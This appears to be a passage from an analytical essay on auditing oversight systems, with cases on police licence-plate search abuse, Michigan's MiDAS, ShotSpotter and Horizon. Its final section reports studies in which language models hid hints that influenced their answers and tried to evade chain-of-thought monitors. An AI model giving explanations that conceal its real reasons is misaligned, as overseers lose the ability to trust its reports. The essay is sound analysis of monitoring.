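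The choice of sites creates another bias. Smith got into most of his control rooms through the contacts of one CCTV manager, and he warns against treating his findings as representative. Managers who agree to let a researcher in may run better rooms than those who refuse, in which case misconduct elsewhere could be more common than these studies suggest.

Interviews are quicker to arrange than months of observation, but they are a weaker source on misconduct. For *Reading the Same Data Differently* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 officials and 26 supervised people in China's community corrections system. Most of the supervised people wore GPS ankle monitors. From interviews like these, researchers can learn how officials interpret an odd location record and compare the two sides' accounts. But an official who ignores alerts about a friend is unlikely to mention it, and the friend has no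 reason to either.

The kinds of failure in these studies are a better guide to human oversight today than the rates. Researchers found operators using the cameras for private purposes and watching people without cause in British control rooms in the 1990s and in Argentina two decades later, despite large differences in equipment, staff and police. Anyone measuring human overseers today should look for both, check whether overseers fail to act on harm they see, and ask what managers have told staff to watch or ignore.

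The police force with the search log could do this by placing an observer with its sergeants for several weeks. The observer would note which searches each sergeant opens or skips, the reason the sergeant gives, and any spoken instructions from above. Suppose the sergeants skip every search by senior detectives because an inspector told them to. The force should count the abuses missed this way in its typical-practice baseline, since those misses are part of current practice. But before it credits the software with catching these abuses, it needs to know whether the inspector will also have those detectives removed from the software's list.

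## How automated records expose departures from the rules

Researchers sat in control rooms for months because no record showed why a camera operator had zoomed in on someone. Automated systems can record decisions and searches as they happen, so misconduct may be easier to find when a machine does the work or keeps the log.

### Why an algorithm can be easier to question than a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about discrimination law. Suppose a firm hires fewer women than men, and a court has to decide whether the firm treated women unfairly or the gap has some other cause. The managers may lie about their reasons or not know them. Statistics can show that discrimination is common without showing that it affected a particular decision. In one well-known experiment, employers in Boston and Chicago received otherwise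 identical résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, but this didn't prove that a given employer had rejected a given applicant because of race.

When an algorithm screens job applicants, its builders have to make explicit choices that a manager can leave vague. A manager can say he wants "good workers", but a program that learns from past employees needs a definite outcome to predict, such as sales revenue. The builders also have to choose which information the program may use, which past cases it learns from, and how it learns from them. The firm can store all of this and give it to a court. An outsider can then repeat the training with a different choice, or run the program again on the same applicant with one detail changed. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what such a program will do just by reading its code, but they think these experiments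 are enough.

The same method could expose unfair decisions by the police force's software. Suppose the software gives each search a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags any score of 70 or more. It flags a search that a constable made at 2 a.m., and she complains. An auditor takes the stored version of the software and re-runs the decision, changing one detail at a time:

| Detail changed | Score | Flagged? |
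|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | Yes |
| The constable's sex | 74 | Yes |
| Time of the search, to 2 p.m. | 58 | No |

The hour of the search changed the score. The auditor examines the training and finds that the force taught the software to predict which searches sergeants would report. Sergeants may simply be quicker to report night staff. The auditor therefore retrains the software to predict which searches an outside investigator would confirm as improper. If the new version scores the constable's search at 58 whatever the hour, the fault lay in using sergeants' reports as the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues say that choosing to predict a human judgement instead of the underlying fact is perhaps the most important way that builders introduce bias by accident.

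The auditor couldn't re-run a sergeant's decision in this way.

The unchanged score in the second row doesn't prove that the software treats men and women equally. If most of the force's women work nights, the software could flag them more often without using their sex. The auditor would also have to compare how often the software wrongly flags men and women.

The argument holds only if the organisation stores the program, its training data and its stated outcome, and lets outsiders examine them. Companies that sell algorithms to public bodies often want to keep the details secret. The program also has to stay fixed long enough for someone to test it, and systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, may leave no old version to re-run. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. If people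 can overrule the program, its records can show when they did so, but their reasons are as hard to establish as they would be without the program.

An overseer built on a rented language model would meet only some of these conditions. The police force probably wouldn't have the training data, and the supplier might withdraw the version that made a disputed decision. The model might give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would need to run each variation many times. The auditor would also have to test any explanation the model wrote, since it might not match the real reason for the decision.

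Re-running also works only for decisions that a machine made. When a detective looks up an ex-partner, there is no program to test, so an investigator has to rely on the log of the detective's searches.

### What a log must do to expose misconduct

A log can be long and detailed without helping anyone find misconduct. To be useful for this, it has to meet five conditions:

- **It covers every act.** If the police force logs searches on office computers but not on phones, an officer can use a phone.
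- **It identifies the person who acted.** A shared password leaves a record of the account and not of the person.
- **It gives the true reason.** "Investigation" could describe a murder inquiry or a search for a daughter's new boyfriend.
- **It resists alteration.** Neither the officer nor a sympathetic manager should be able to delete an entry or remove the details that matter.
- **Someone independent reads it and has a standard to compare it with.** The reader must be free to report what they find, and must know which searches the rules allow.

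A log that fails one of these conditions may still expose misconduct if it does well on the others. For example, giving a false reason for his searches won't hide a stalker for long if a reader notices that he has searched for the same car 400 times. A false reason is much more likely to protect an officer who looks up one address and sells it.

### Stalking with a licence-plate network

Flock Safety, an American company, runs a network of more than 120,000 roadside cameras that record the licence plates of passing cars. Police officers can search for a plate without a warrant and see where the cameras have recorded the car. Flock logs the searches, so in principle a police department can find out which officers searched for which plates.

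In August 2026, The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* reported that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of using licence plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 of the 50, police investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners, or women they wanted to meet. In Florida, a deputy using a Flock competitor's system allegedly put a young actress on a watch list, then sped after her car and nearly caused a head-on crash.

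One of the accused was the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia. Logs show about 600 searches for the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. His ex-girlfriend had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times before the chief told her he had used Flock. He claimed to have looked only once. She learned the real number from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released by police departments. A judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove the stalking was continuing, although Flock had logged each search. State investigators arrested the chief three months later, and he died before trial.

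The Post and the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describe how some of the other cases came to light:

| Place | Alleged searches | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 in two months | The people tracked looked up their plates on Have I Been Flocked |
| Revere, Massachusetts | Number not given | The officer's former girlfriend complained to the police |
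| Indian River County, Florida | Hundreds | A reporter noticed a pattern in public logs |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days | An audit |
| Albany, Georgia (five officers) | Number not given | Flock's automated audit feature |

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, says victims exposed most of the cases it collected by going to the police, and internal investigations exposed only a few. Its list now has about 90 entries, but it shows what first exposed the officer in fewer than 20 of them. Those cases are split fairly evenly among victims, reporters and audits. Half of the audit cases are from July and August 2026, so the institute's summary may describe the earlier cases better than the recent ones.

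In some cases there were so many searches that it seems nobody was reading the logs. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A weekly count of each officer's searches for each plate would have made him stand out almost immediately.

Even a careful reader of the logs could have accused the wrong officer in some cases. Prosecutors in Indianapolis say that one officer used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026), a broader collection that also includes camera errors, describes a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access to the system. The log would identify the deputy but not the co-worker.

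### The reasons officers gave

Officers have to enter a reason for each search, but until recently they could write almost anything. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer admitted searching for his then-girlfriend's car and labelling the searches "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. A sheriff in Idaho who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that his office couldn't prove a crime.

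Vague reasons are common in honest work too, which makes dishonest ones harder to spot. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, cites a sample of 11.4 million searches where more than 14% of entries contained only the word "investigation". In Norfolk, Virginia, the reasons "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. According to the Institute for Justice, nobody noticed that one officer there repeatedly wrote "la la la la".

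Publicity can lead officers to give less informative reasons for their searches. Journalists searching the logs for words such as "immigration" had found thousands of searches connected with immigration enforcement, as well as one by a Texas officer looking for a woman who'd had an abortion. The ACLU predicted that officers would respond by leaving such words out. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’ About Why They Use Flock* later reported that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area had told officers to be as vague as they were allowed to be, because the public could request the logs.

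According to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Flock has required officers to choose an offence type from a list since December 2025. This prevents them from entering nonsense such as "la la la la" as the offence type, but an officer who uses a search to stalk someone can still choose a listed offence, such as "stalking".

Some departments also block searches that contain forbidden words. Van Pelt (2025), in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, says that Flock doesn't log these blocked attempts. He runs Have I Been Flocked and is a fierce critic of the company. If he is right, an officer can change the reason and search again, and only the acceptable reason will be recorded, even though the blocked attempt would have been better evidence of what the officer was doing.

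### Flock's reply

Flock Safety replies in *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) that reported misuse is rare among its more than 140,000 monthly users, and that its permanent logs often helped identify the officers responsible. The company argues that bad officers would behave just as badly without the technology and be less likely to get caught.

If all 46 Flock users in the Post's count were still active, they would be about one in 3,000 of the company's monthly users. But the count covers only officers who got caught, and a true rate would need an estimate of how many didn't. Cases have accumulated quickly since the Post published its count, though this may be because departments started looking, not because abuse became more common.

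Flock has a stronger case when it says that its logs supply evidence. They gave an investigator in Milwaukee nearly 180 searches, each with a time, where otherwise there would have been only a victim's suspicion and perhaps some text messages. No comparable record existed for most of the people whom control-room operators ogled in the 1990s. However, evidence that helps to prove a case after a complaint won't necessarily prompt anyone to look for one. The Braselton log was good evidence, but it didn't alert anyone during more than a year of searches.

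David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, told the Post that more than 40 officers had faced discipline or charges who otherwise would not have, "thank you to Flock". This compares Flock with a world where the same officers committed the same abuses and left no log. But most of them couldn't have followed a car from their desks without a plate-reader network. A fair comparison would count the abuses the network made possible as well as those its logs exposed. Some of these officers might have misused another database instead, as officers did before Flock existed.

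### The December 2025 change to the shared logs

Flock keeps two kinds of log for each police department. One records searches by the department's own officers. The other, the Network Audit, records searches of the department's cameras, including those by officers elsewhere, so the department can catch abuse by another town's police.

In June 2025, Flock Safety promised in *Setting the Record Straight* that every search and its reason would stay permanently in the audit trail of every department whose cameras the search covered, according to a passage van Pelt quotes. Six months later, Flock removed much of this information from the Network Audit. An email from a Flock executive to police customers, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (Colwell, 2025), said the log would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the written reason. It would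 keep the searching department's name, the date, the offence type and an identification number.

Colwell justified the change as a way "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety", and planned it for 31 January 2026. Van Pelt quotes a police department that said, in reply to a records request, that officer names, plates and vehicle descriptions were already gone by 11 December. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* also reported that Flock had "severely limited" the information in its logs.

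Flock was responding to a real problem, because several police departments had released logs without removing the plates. This exposed millions of searches, many from active investigations elsewhere. A suspect could have looked up his own car to find out whether the police were looking for it. But Flock could have removed these details from only the copies that departments release to the public. Instead, it also removed them from the copies that departments use to check on one another.

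Suppose an officer in one town searches 400 times for his ex-wife's car, using a neighbouring town's cameras. Under the old system, the neighbouring department could have sorted its Network Audit by plate and found 400 entries with the same officer's name. It now has 400 entries, each with a different identification number, mixed in with other searches from the officer's department. To learn more about a search, it has to give the number to that department and ask, according to Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*. The neighbouring department can therefore investigate one suspicious search, but it is very hard for it to notice that 400 searches belong together.

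The officer's own department still has a log that covers him, so Flock is right that a record exists. This is little help if the officer runs the department, as in Braselton, or if his supervisors are friends. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief and his deputy resigned over allegations that they had used Flock to track the chief's ex-wife. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a fellow officer's misuse of Flock allegedly used it to track someone too. Prosecutors charged the detective with misconduct in public office and misuse of a GPS device. A second complete copy of the log, held by a department with no ties to the officer, would have been a useful safeguard in cases like these.

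The change also made it harder for people to discover that a police officer was tracking them. Victims in Milwaukee and Stow, Massachusetts, found out through Have I Been Flocked, which relied on names and plates in the released Network Audits. Reporters can still find suspicious patterns when a department releases its own officers' log, but whether it does depends on state law and the department's cooperation.

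### Software that reads the log

In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one car or searches by an off-duty officer. It oversees people automatically, like the software the imaginary police force is considering. The feature was voluntary, and about one department in four had turned it on when the Post asked. Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* describes the five arrests in Albany as the first publicly confirmed case of the feature helping to find alleged misconduct. In August, Savannah's police department fired six employees after Flock's audit function alerted it to misuse.

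These results suggest that the software can improve on typical practice, which in many departments was not to read the log at all. They don't include its false alarm rate or its miss rate. A department could measure the miss rate with planted tests.

Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Flock will require every police customer to use the feature by 1 January 2027. The system will lock out a flagged user until the department has reviewed the flag. Officers will also have to enter a code linking each search to a case in their department's records. They can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

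A case code is more useful than a reason such as "investigation", because a reviewer can open the case and see whether it involves the car. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told the Post that requiring case numbers would make lying harder. The ACLU also points out that officers can enter the wrong number, and that outsiders usually can't tell from a number what the case is about. The requirement will therefore help most in departments where someone compares the search with the case file, though that person will usually work for the same department as the officer. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice would require a warrant, so that a judge decides on each search in advance. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, objects that this could delay the response to urgent threats.

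### When truckers kept to their hours and drove faster

A log can meet most of the five conditions and still fail to prevent the harm the rule was meant to prevent. For example, federal rules generally allow American truck drivers to drive for no more than 11 hours after ten hours off duty, because tired drivers are dangerous. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper and could easily write down 11 hours after driving for 13. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which is connected to the engine and records when the truck moves.

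In *Data Driven* (2022), Karen Levy, a sociologist who spent years interviewing truckers and observing their work, argues that many drivers broke the rules on driving hours because of how the industry pays them. They typically earn money by the mile, and often earn little or nothing while they wait for a warehouse to load the truck. Electronic logging devices made it harder to lie about driving time, but they didn't shorten the wait or change the pay. A driver who loses three hours at a warehouse still has to make the same delivery in less time.

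Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested how the electronic-log mandate affected safety in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). Using federal inspection and crash records from before and after the mandate, they compared small trucking companies with the largest ones, most of which already had electronic logs and so were affected much less. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply, especially among small companies, but crashes didn't fall. Citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, rose among small companies' drivers.

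A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour, can cover the same distance in the permitted 11 hours by averaging about 65. The mandate doesn't require the device to record speed, so his log shows no violation. He may be less tired, but the added risk of driving faster could cancel out the benefit of the extra rest.

The citations are imperfect evidence of speeding because they count only what police noticed. The comparison with large companies makes it less likely that a general increase in traffic enforcement or a busy year for freight explains the rise, though either could have affected small companies differently. The crash result is stronger evidence. The devices clearly improved compliance with the hours rules, but the purpose of those rules is to prevent crashes.

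The device detects when the truck is moving, but it depends on the driver to enter whether he is working or resting when the truck is parked. A driver who spends two hours helping to unload can record that time as rest. Stricter recording of driving time gives him more reason to do so, since hours recorded as rest can count towards his required break.

Police officers could respond to mandatory audits in similar ways. An officer who knows that the software looks for repeated searches could ask colleagues to run some of them, use a different police database, or attach a real case number to a search for his ex-wife. The share of searches with a valid case number would rise even if the stalking continued. To find out whether the audits work, a department should therefore also compare a sample of searches with their case files, check for unusual activity in its other databases, and track complaints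 from officers' former partners.

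## How automation moves discretion out of sight

A search log can show which officer looked up which car, but usually not who decided what the auditing software would flag as suspicious, or who set it to skip certain officers. One such setting can affect every search for years, while a sergeant who does a friend a favour affects one search.

### From the front desk to the design office

Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over this work from the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After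 a new law in 1986, they just typed in the forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected.

Traffic fines changed in the same way. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give only a reprimand, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the system that replaced this, a camera photographs the licence plate and a computer sends a fixed fine. The law no longer lets anyone take a missing sign into account.

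Somebody still had to turn the law into instructions for the computer. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, lawyers and IT experts gained the discretion that front-line officials lost, because they decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the student grant system used an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected.

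The old system wasn't better. Officials could look out of the window to see who came by car, which a computer doesn't do, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them. They worry that nobody was supervising the designers. Politicians approved the budgets and the changes to the law but never openly debated whether this shift was desirable.

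Both Dutch agencies applied detailed rules to huge numbers of similar cases, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing would change in the same way. An overseer that reads police searches has to apply much vaguer rules, so its designers have more to decide.

### Choices that remain after automation

The imaginary police force's software would leave people with at least six kinds of choice. First, someone has to define an improper search. A detective who looks up a strange car parked outside his own house might be investigating a threat or being nosy. If the designers count every search near an officer's home as improper, they have made a rule that may not be in the force's manual.

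People also make choices when they create the training data. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a police data operator who entered colleagues' paper reports into a mapping system. Some reports had only "susp." in the details field. The system offered her a list of offences, and after a moment she picked "Theft". Anyone who later trained software on that database would find a suspected theft, with no sign that the operator had guessed.

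Then someone sets the threshold. Suppose the software flags searches that score 70 or more, which catches 140 of the 200 abuses and produces 1,000 false alarms. A manager who is short of investigators raises the threshold to 80, so the software catches 100 abuses and produces 400 false alarms. This may be a sensible use of staff, but it lets another 40 abuses through each year, and the manager may think of it as a technical adjustment.

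How the software presents its results also matters. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%, separate from the effect of the prediction itself. Albright attributes this to judges being able to point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime. People who never appear in court therefore influence who goes free when they decide which scores lead to a lenient recommendation.

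Exceptions and case selection can hide even more. Suppose senior detectives carry out 40 of the 200 improper searches, and an inspector has those 40 removed from the software's list. The software still catches 70% of the improper searches it checks, so its reported miss rate stays at 30%. But it now catches only 112 of the 200, so the miss rate for the whole force is 44%. An evaluator who tests the software only on the searches it receives won't detect this higher rate.

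Finally, people decide what to do with the flags.

### What staff do with the output

*The 'uberization of policing'*, by Sandhu and Fussey, likens predictive policing software, which is meant to tell officers where to go, to the app that directs Uber drivers. Officers don't always go where the software sends them. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) combines two ethnographies, one of a large urban police department and one of a midsized criminal court. The police fieldwork consisted of interviews, ride-alongs and participant observation with the Los Angeles Police Department from 2013 to 2018, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) of Brayne's later book.

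In both places, supporters of the software presented it as more objective than gut feeling. Many of the people who were expected to use it feared that it would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted by using it late, half-heartedly or not at all, and by obscuring the data it relied on. Police officers have also interfered with the antennae on their patrol cars to limit what managers could find out. The police were under more pressure to use the software than the court's legal staff, who could ignore it without consequences.

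Brayne and Christin conclude that these technologies move discretion to "less visible—and therefore less accountable" parts of an organisation rather than replacing it. Evidence from two organisations shows that this can happen, but not how often it does or whether the total amount of discretion rises or falls.

Some resistance is easy to see. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing risk tool, and argues that personal distrust of the tool can't explain this. *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. These departures could be counted because each decision could be compared with a recommendation.

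Selective use is harder to detect. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive decisions. Suppose a judge jails 20 defendants, ten with high scores and ten with low ones, and mentions the score only when it is high. Each written reason is accurate, but someone who reads only the reasons will think the judge follows the software. An auditor needs all 20 scores to see that the judge would probably have jailed these defendants whatever their scores.

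In digital policing, the rules leave officers room to choose. Fussey and Sandhu (2020), in *Surveillance arbitration in the era of digital policing*, interviewed 57 people involved in digital surveillance in four UK police forces between 2017 and 2019. Much of the relevant law predates the technology, so officers had to work out how it applied. One said that the rules for watching a suspect's house were clear, but that repeatedly checking the suspect's social media was "more of a judgement call". Analysts also decided how much to pass on about a suspect's friends, who weren't suspected of anything. Fussey and Sandhu call this work "surveillance arbitration".

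Some officers treated the uncertainty as permission to collect everything they could. Others held back, mostly because they feared legal trouble or didn't want to sift through so much data. A citizen's privacy therefore depended partly on which officer handled the case.

Authorisation records can conceal this discretion. In undercover work against online child abuse, officers may have to decide too quickly to ask a supervisor. They therefore request permission in advance for a wide range of actions, some of which may turn out to be disproportionate. The record will show that each action was authorised, though nobody may have considered whether it was necessary in that situation.

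Other searches leave no police record. The head of a gang unit told Fussey and Sandhu about colleagues who trawled suspects' Facebook accounts on their personal computers. He called them "ethical hackers" and the work "off the record". The officers spoke freely about this, probably because they saw it as good police work, but the interviews can't show how common it was.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

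ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that police departments use to detect gunfire. An algorithm classifies each loud noise. Before the company, now called SoundThinking, alerts the police to a gunshot, an employee listens to the recording and can overrule the algorithm.

In 2020, Chicago police charged Michael Williams with murdering a man inside his car. The case included ShotSpotter evidence, and pretrial hearings revealed that ShotSpotter's algorithm had first classified the noise as a firecracker, with 98% confidence, before a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

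The Associated Press later obtained the reviewers' 19-page guidelines. Reviewers were supposed to consider whether the noise had the rhythm of gunfire and whether its audio pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", but they could let a compelling recording override everything else. The company aimed to classify each noise and alert the police in under a minute. In 2021 it said that its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. Employees could also change the location or the number of shots on request, according to KTVZ's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*.

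The reviewer in the Williams case may have been right about the noise, since someone had been shot. But an outsider can't tell from the new label why the reviewer changed it. Defence lawyers found the change, yet the company argued in court for more than a year that the operations document was a trade secret. The public defender's office said it received only this document after several subpoenas for guidelines and scientific protocols.

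Williams's lawyers also said that an analyst had moved the gunfire's location by a mile, but court documents later showed that the original alert and the detailed report gave the same intersection (ABA Journal, *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client*). After Chicago settled with Williams in March 2026, SoundThinking (2026) said that its system identifies gunfire, not individuals, and that police and prosecutors alone decide whom to arrest and charge. That is a fair point about the charge, but it doesn't explain why the label was changed.

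The reviewers also make it harder to tell how accurate the AI is. The company says its real-time detections are 97% accurate and that a firm it commissioned has verified this. But that figure covers the algorithm and the reviewers together, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers help. The company says its data prove that they do. Geoffrey Morrison, who took part in a study where people were worse than software at identifying voices, told the Associated Press that the company should demonstrate this with a test, such as playing recordings of known gunshots and fireworks to the algorithm alone, then to the algorithm and a reviewer together.

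Max (2023), who was one of Williams's lawyers, reports in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* that police in some places find no evidence of gunfire in 89% of the investigations that ShotSpotter starts. That figure isn't an error rate, because a real shot can leave nothing for an officer to find. But it is so far above the 3% error rate the company implies that the result must depend heavily on how people count an error.

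### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by benefit claimants. Until August 2015, the agency could use MiDAS to find a claimant guilty of fraud without any staff member examining the case. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment.

One source of error was how the system handled earnings. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout and lied about it. The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If she didn't answer in time, the system could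 treat her silence as grounds for finding fraud.

Two design choices had therefore changed what counted as a violation. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but the system could infer that intention from an average and an unanswered message. The case record showed a fraud finding and a debt, but it did not show that nobody had checked which weeks the woman worked.

Claimants and their lawyers challenged the findings in court, and the agency went back over its cases. Its review, which it finished in 2017, gave these results:

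| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share of findings that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,000 |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 10,000 |

An earlier partial review had put the figure for software alone at 93%. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not false alarm rates, because the review didn't cover honest claimants the system hadn't flagged. The agency also didn't divide cases between staff and software randomly, so staff involvement may not account for the whole difference.

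The 44% is a poor human baseline. Staff worked within the same system, on suspicions it had helped generate, so the figure doesn't show how well they would have done with weekly wage records and time to phone the claimant. If a vendor claimed that a better system outperformed Michigan's staff, it would be comparing that system with people the previous one had misled.

### Remote access to Post Office accounts

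In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's UK arm. The subpostmasters who ran most branches were self-employed and had to make good any shortfall they couldn't explain. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often treated its figures as proof that the subpostmaster had taken it or falsified the accounts. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

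Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete data in Horizon's record of branch transactions, which appeared to show everything a subpostmaster had done. For years the Post Office denied that anyone else could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch. The log could therefore show a transaction under the wrong person's name, and a subpostmaster who checked it carefully would have found an entry under their own name that they couldn't explain.

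Fujitsu had legitimate reasons to repair faulty data, and some false shortfalls came from bugs in Horizon rather than remote access. But once staff could make changes that looked like a subpostmaster's, the transaction record alone could no longer prove who was responsible. Until 2015, the logs for staff with privileged access showed when they logged on and off, but not what they did.

In December 2019, about 20 years after Horizon's introduction, the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* that remote access to branch accounts was possible without a subpostmaster's knowledge. Establishing this took a lawsuit by 555 claimants, in which Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described the remote access and Fujitsu witnesses had to correct their own evidence. Auditors who had relied on the branch record alone could have re-run the totals repeatedly and got the same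 wrong answer.

### Replaying a language model's decision

Auditors can re-run a language model's decision with one detail changed and read the reasons it writes down, but both checks are less dependable than they look. Kleinberg and colleagues claimed that the ability to re-run decisions this way was the main advantage of algorithms over people.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models disclose what influenced them. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but an auditor shouldn't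 assume so without testing the model in use.

Written reasoning can be more revealing when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing on tasks hard enough to require step-by-step reasoning. Deciding whether a 2 a.m. search looks suspicious may not be hard enough to require it. If the police force's overseer writes that it flagged a constable because her search had no case number, her name may still have influenced the decision. The auditor can learn more by changing the name and rerunning the case than by reading the explanation.

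That test works only if the same case reliably gets the same answer. Companies often run models with deliberate randomness, and removing it doesn't always make the answers consistent. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) set the randomness to zero and gave one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

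The cause was the way servers handle requests in batches. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, which may change everything after it. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

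A verdict of "flag" or "pass" will vary less than a paragraph about Feynman, and verdicts in clear cases may never change, but the cases people dispute are the borderline ones. Suppose the overseer flags the constable's search in 60% of runs, whatever name is on it. An auditor who runs it once with her name and once with a man's will get different verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and might wrongly conclude that the name mattered. With 200 runs of each version, the auditor could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more.

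So machine decisions can't always be replayed exactly. An auditor with the same model, instructions and inputs can measure whether a detail changes the verdict on average. But unless the force has set up its system to repeat runs exactly, the auditor can't be sure of reproducing the run that flagged the constable, and the reasons stored with that run may be incomplete.

### When design choices are easier to check

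Human overseers hide their reasons too, and in far more places. If 40 sergeants review the police log, an investigator who suspects favouritism has to examine the habits of all 40. If software reviews it, the investigator has to examine one threshold, one list of exceptions and one set of instructions, which are usually written down and which a court can order the force to produce. On this view, automation moves discretion to where one good investigation can expose all of it.

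The cases give this reply some support. The Dutch court could reject the designers' interpretation of the travel rules because the system applied one definite reading. Michigan could identify tens of thousands of suspect findings and review them together, which would have been much harder if hundreds of officials had each misjudged a few claimants differently. In Chicago, the defence could find the algorithm's original label because it had survived.

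A court can order someone to disclose a choice only if there is a record of it. ShotSpotter's stored label showed that a reviewer had disagreed with the algorithm, but not why. Fujitsu's early logs of privileged users showed who had logged on, but not which accounts they had changed. Organisations therefore have to record each settings change and manual override, along with the reason for it, when someone makes it.

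Disclosure also has to come in time. If a dispute over a trade secret takes a year, it lasts about as long as Williams spent in jail, and many subpostmasters had served their sentences before the High Court ruled. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision trees, so that people could challenge a rule without suing to find out what it was, and that parliaments or audit offices review such systems. If the police force published everything, officers could learn the threshold and stay just below it, but an outside auditor could inspect the settings in confidence.

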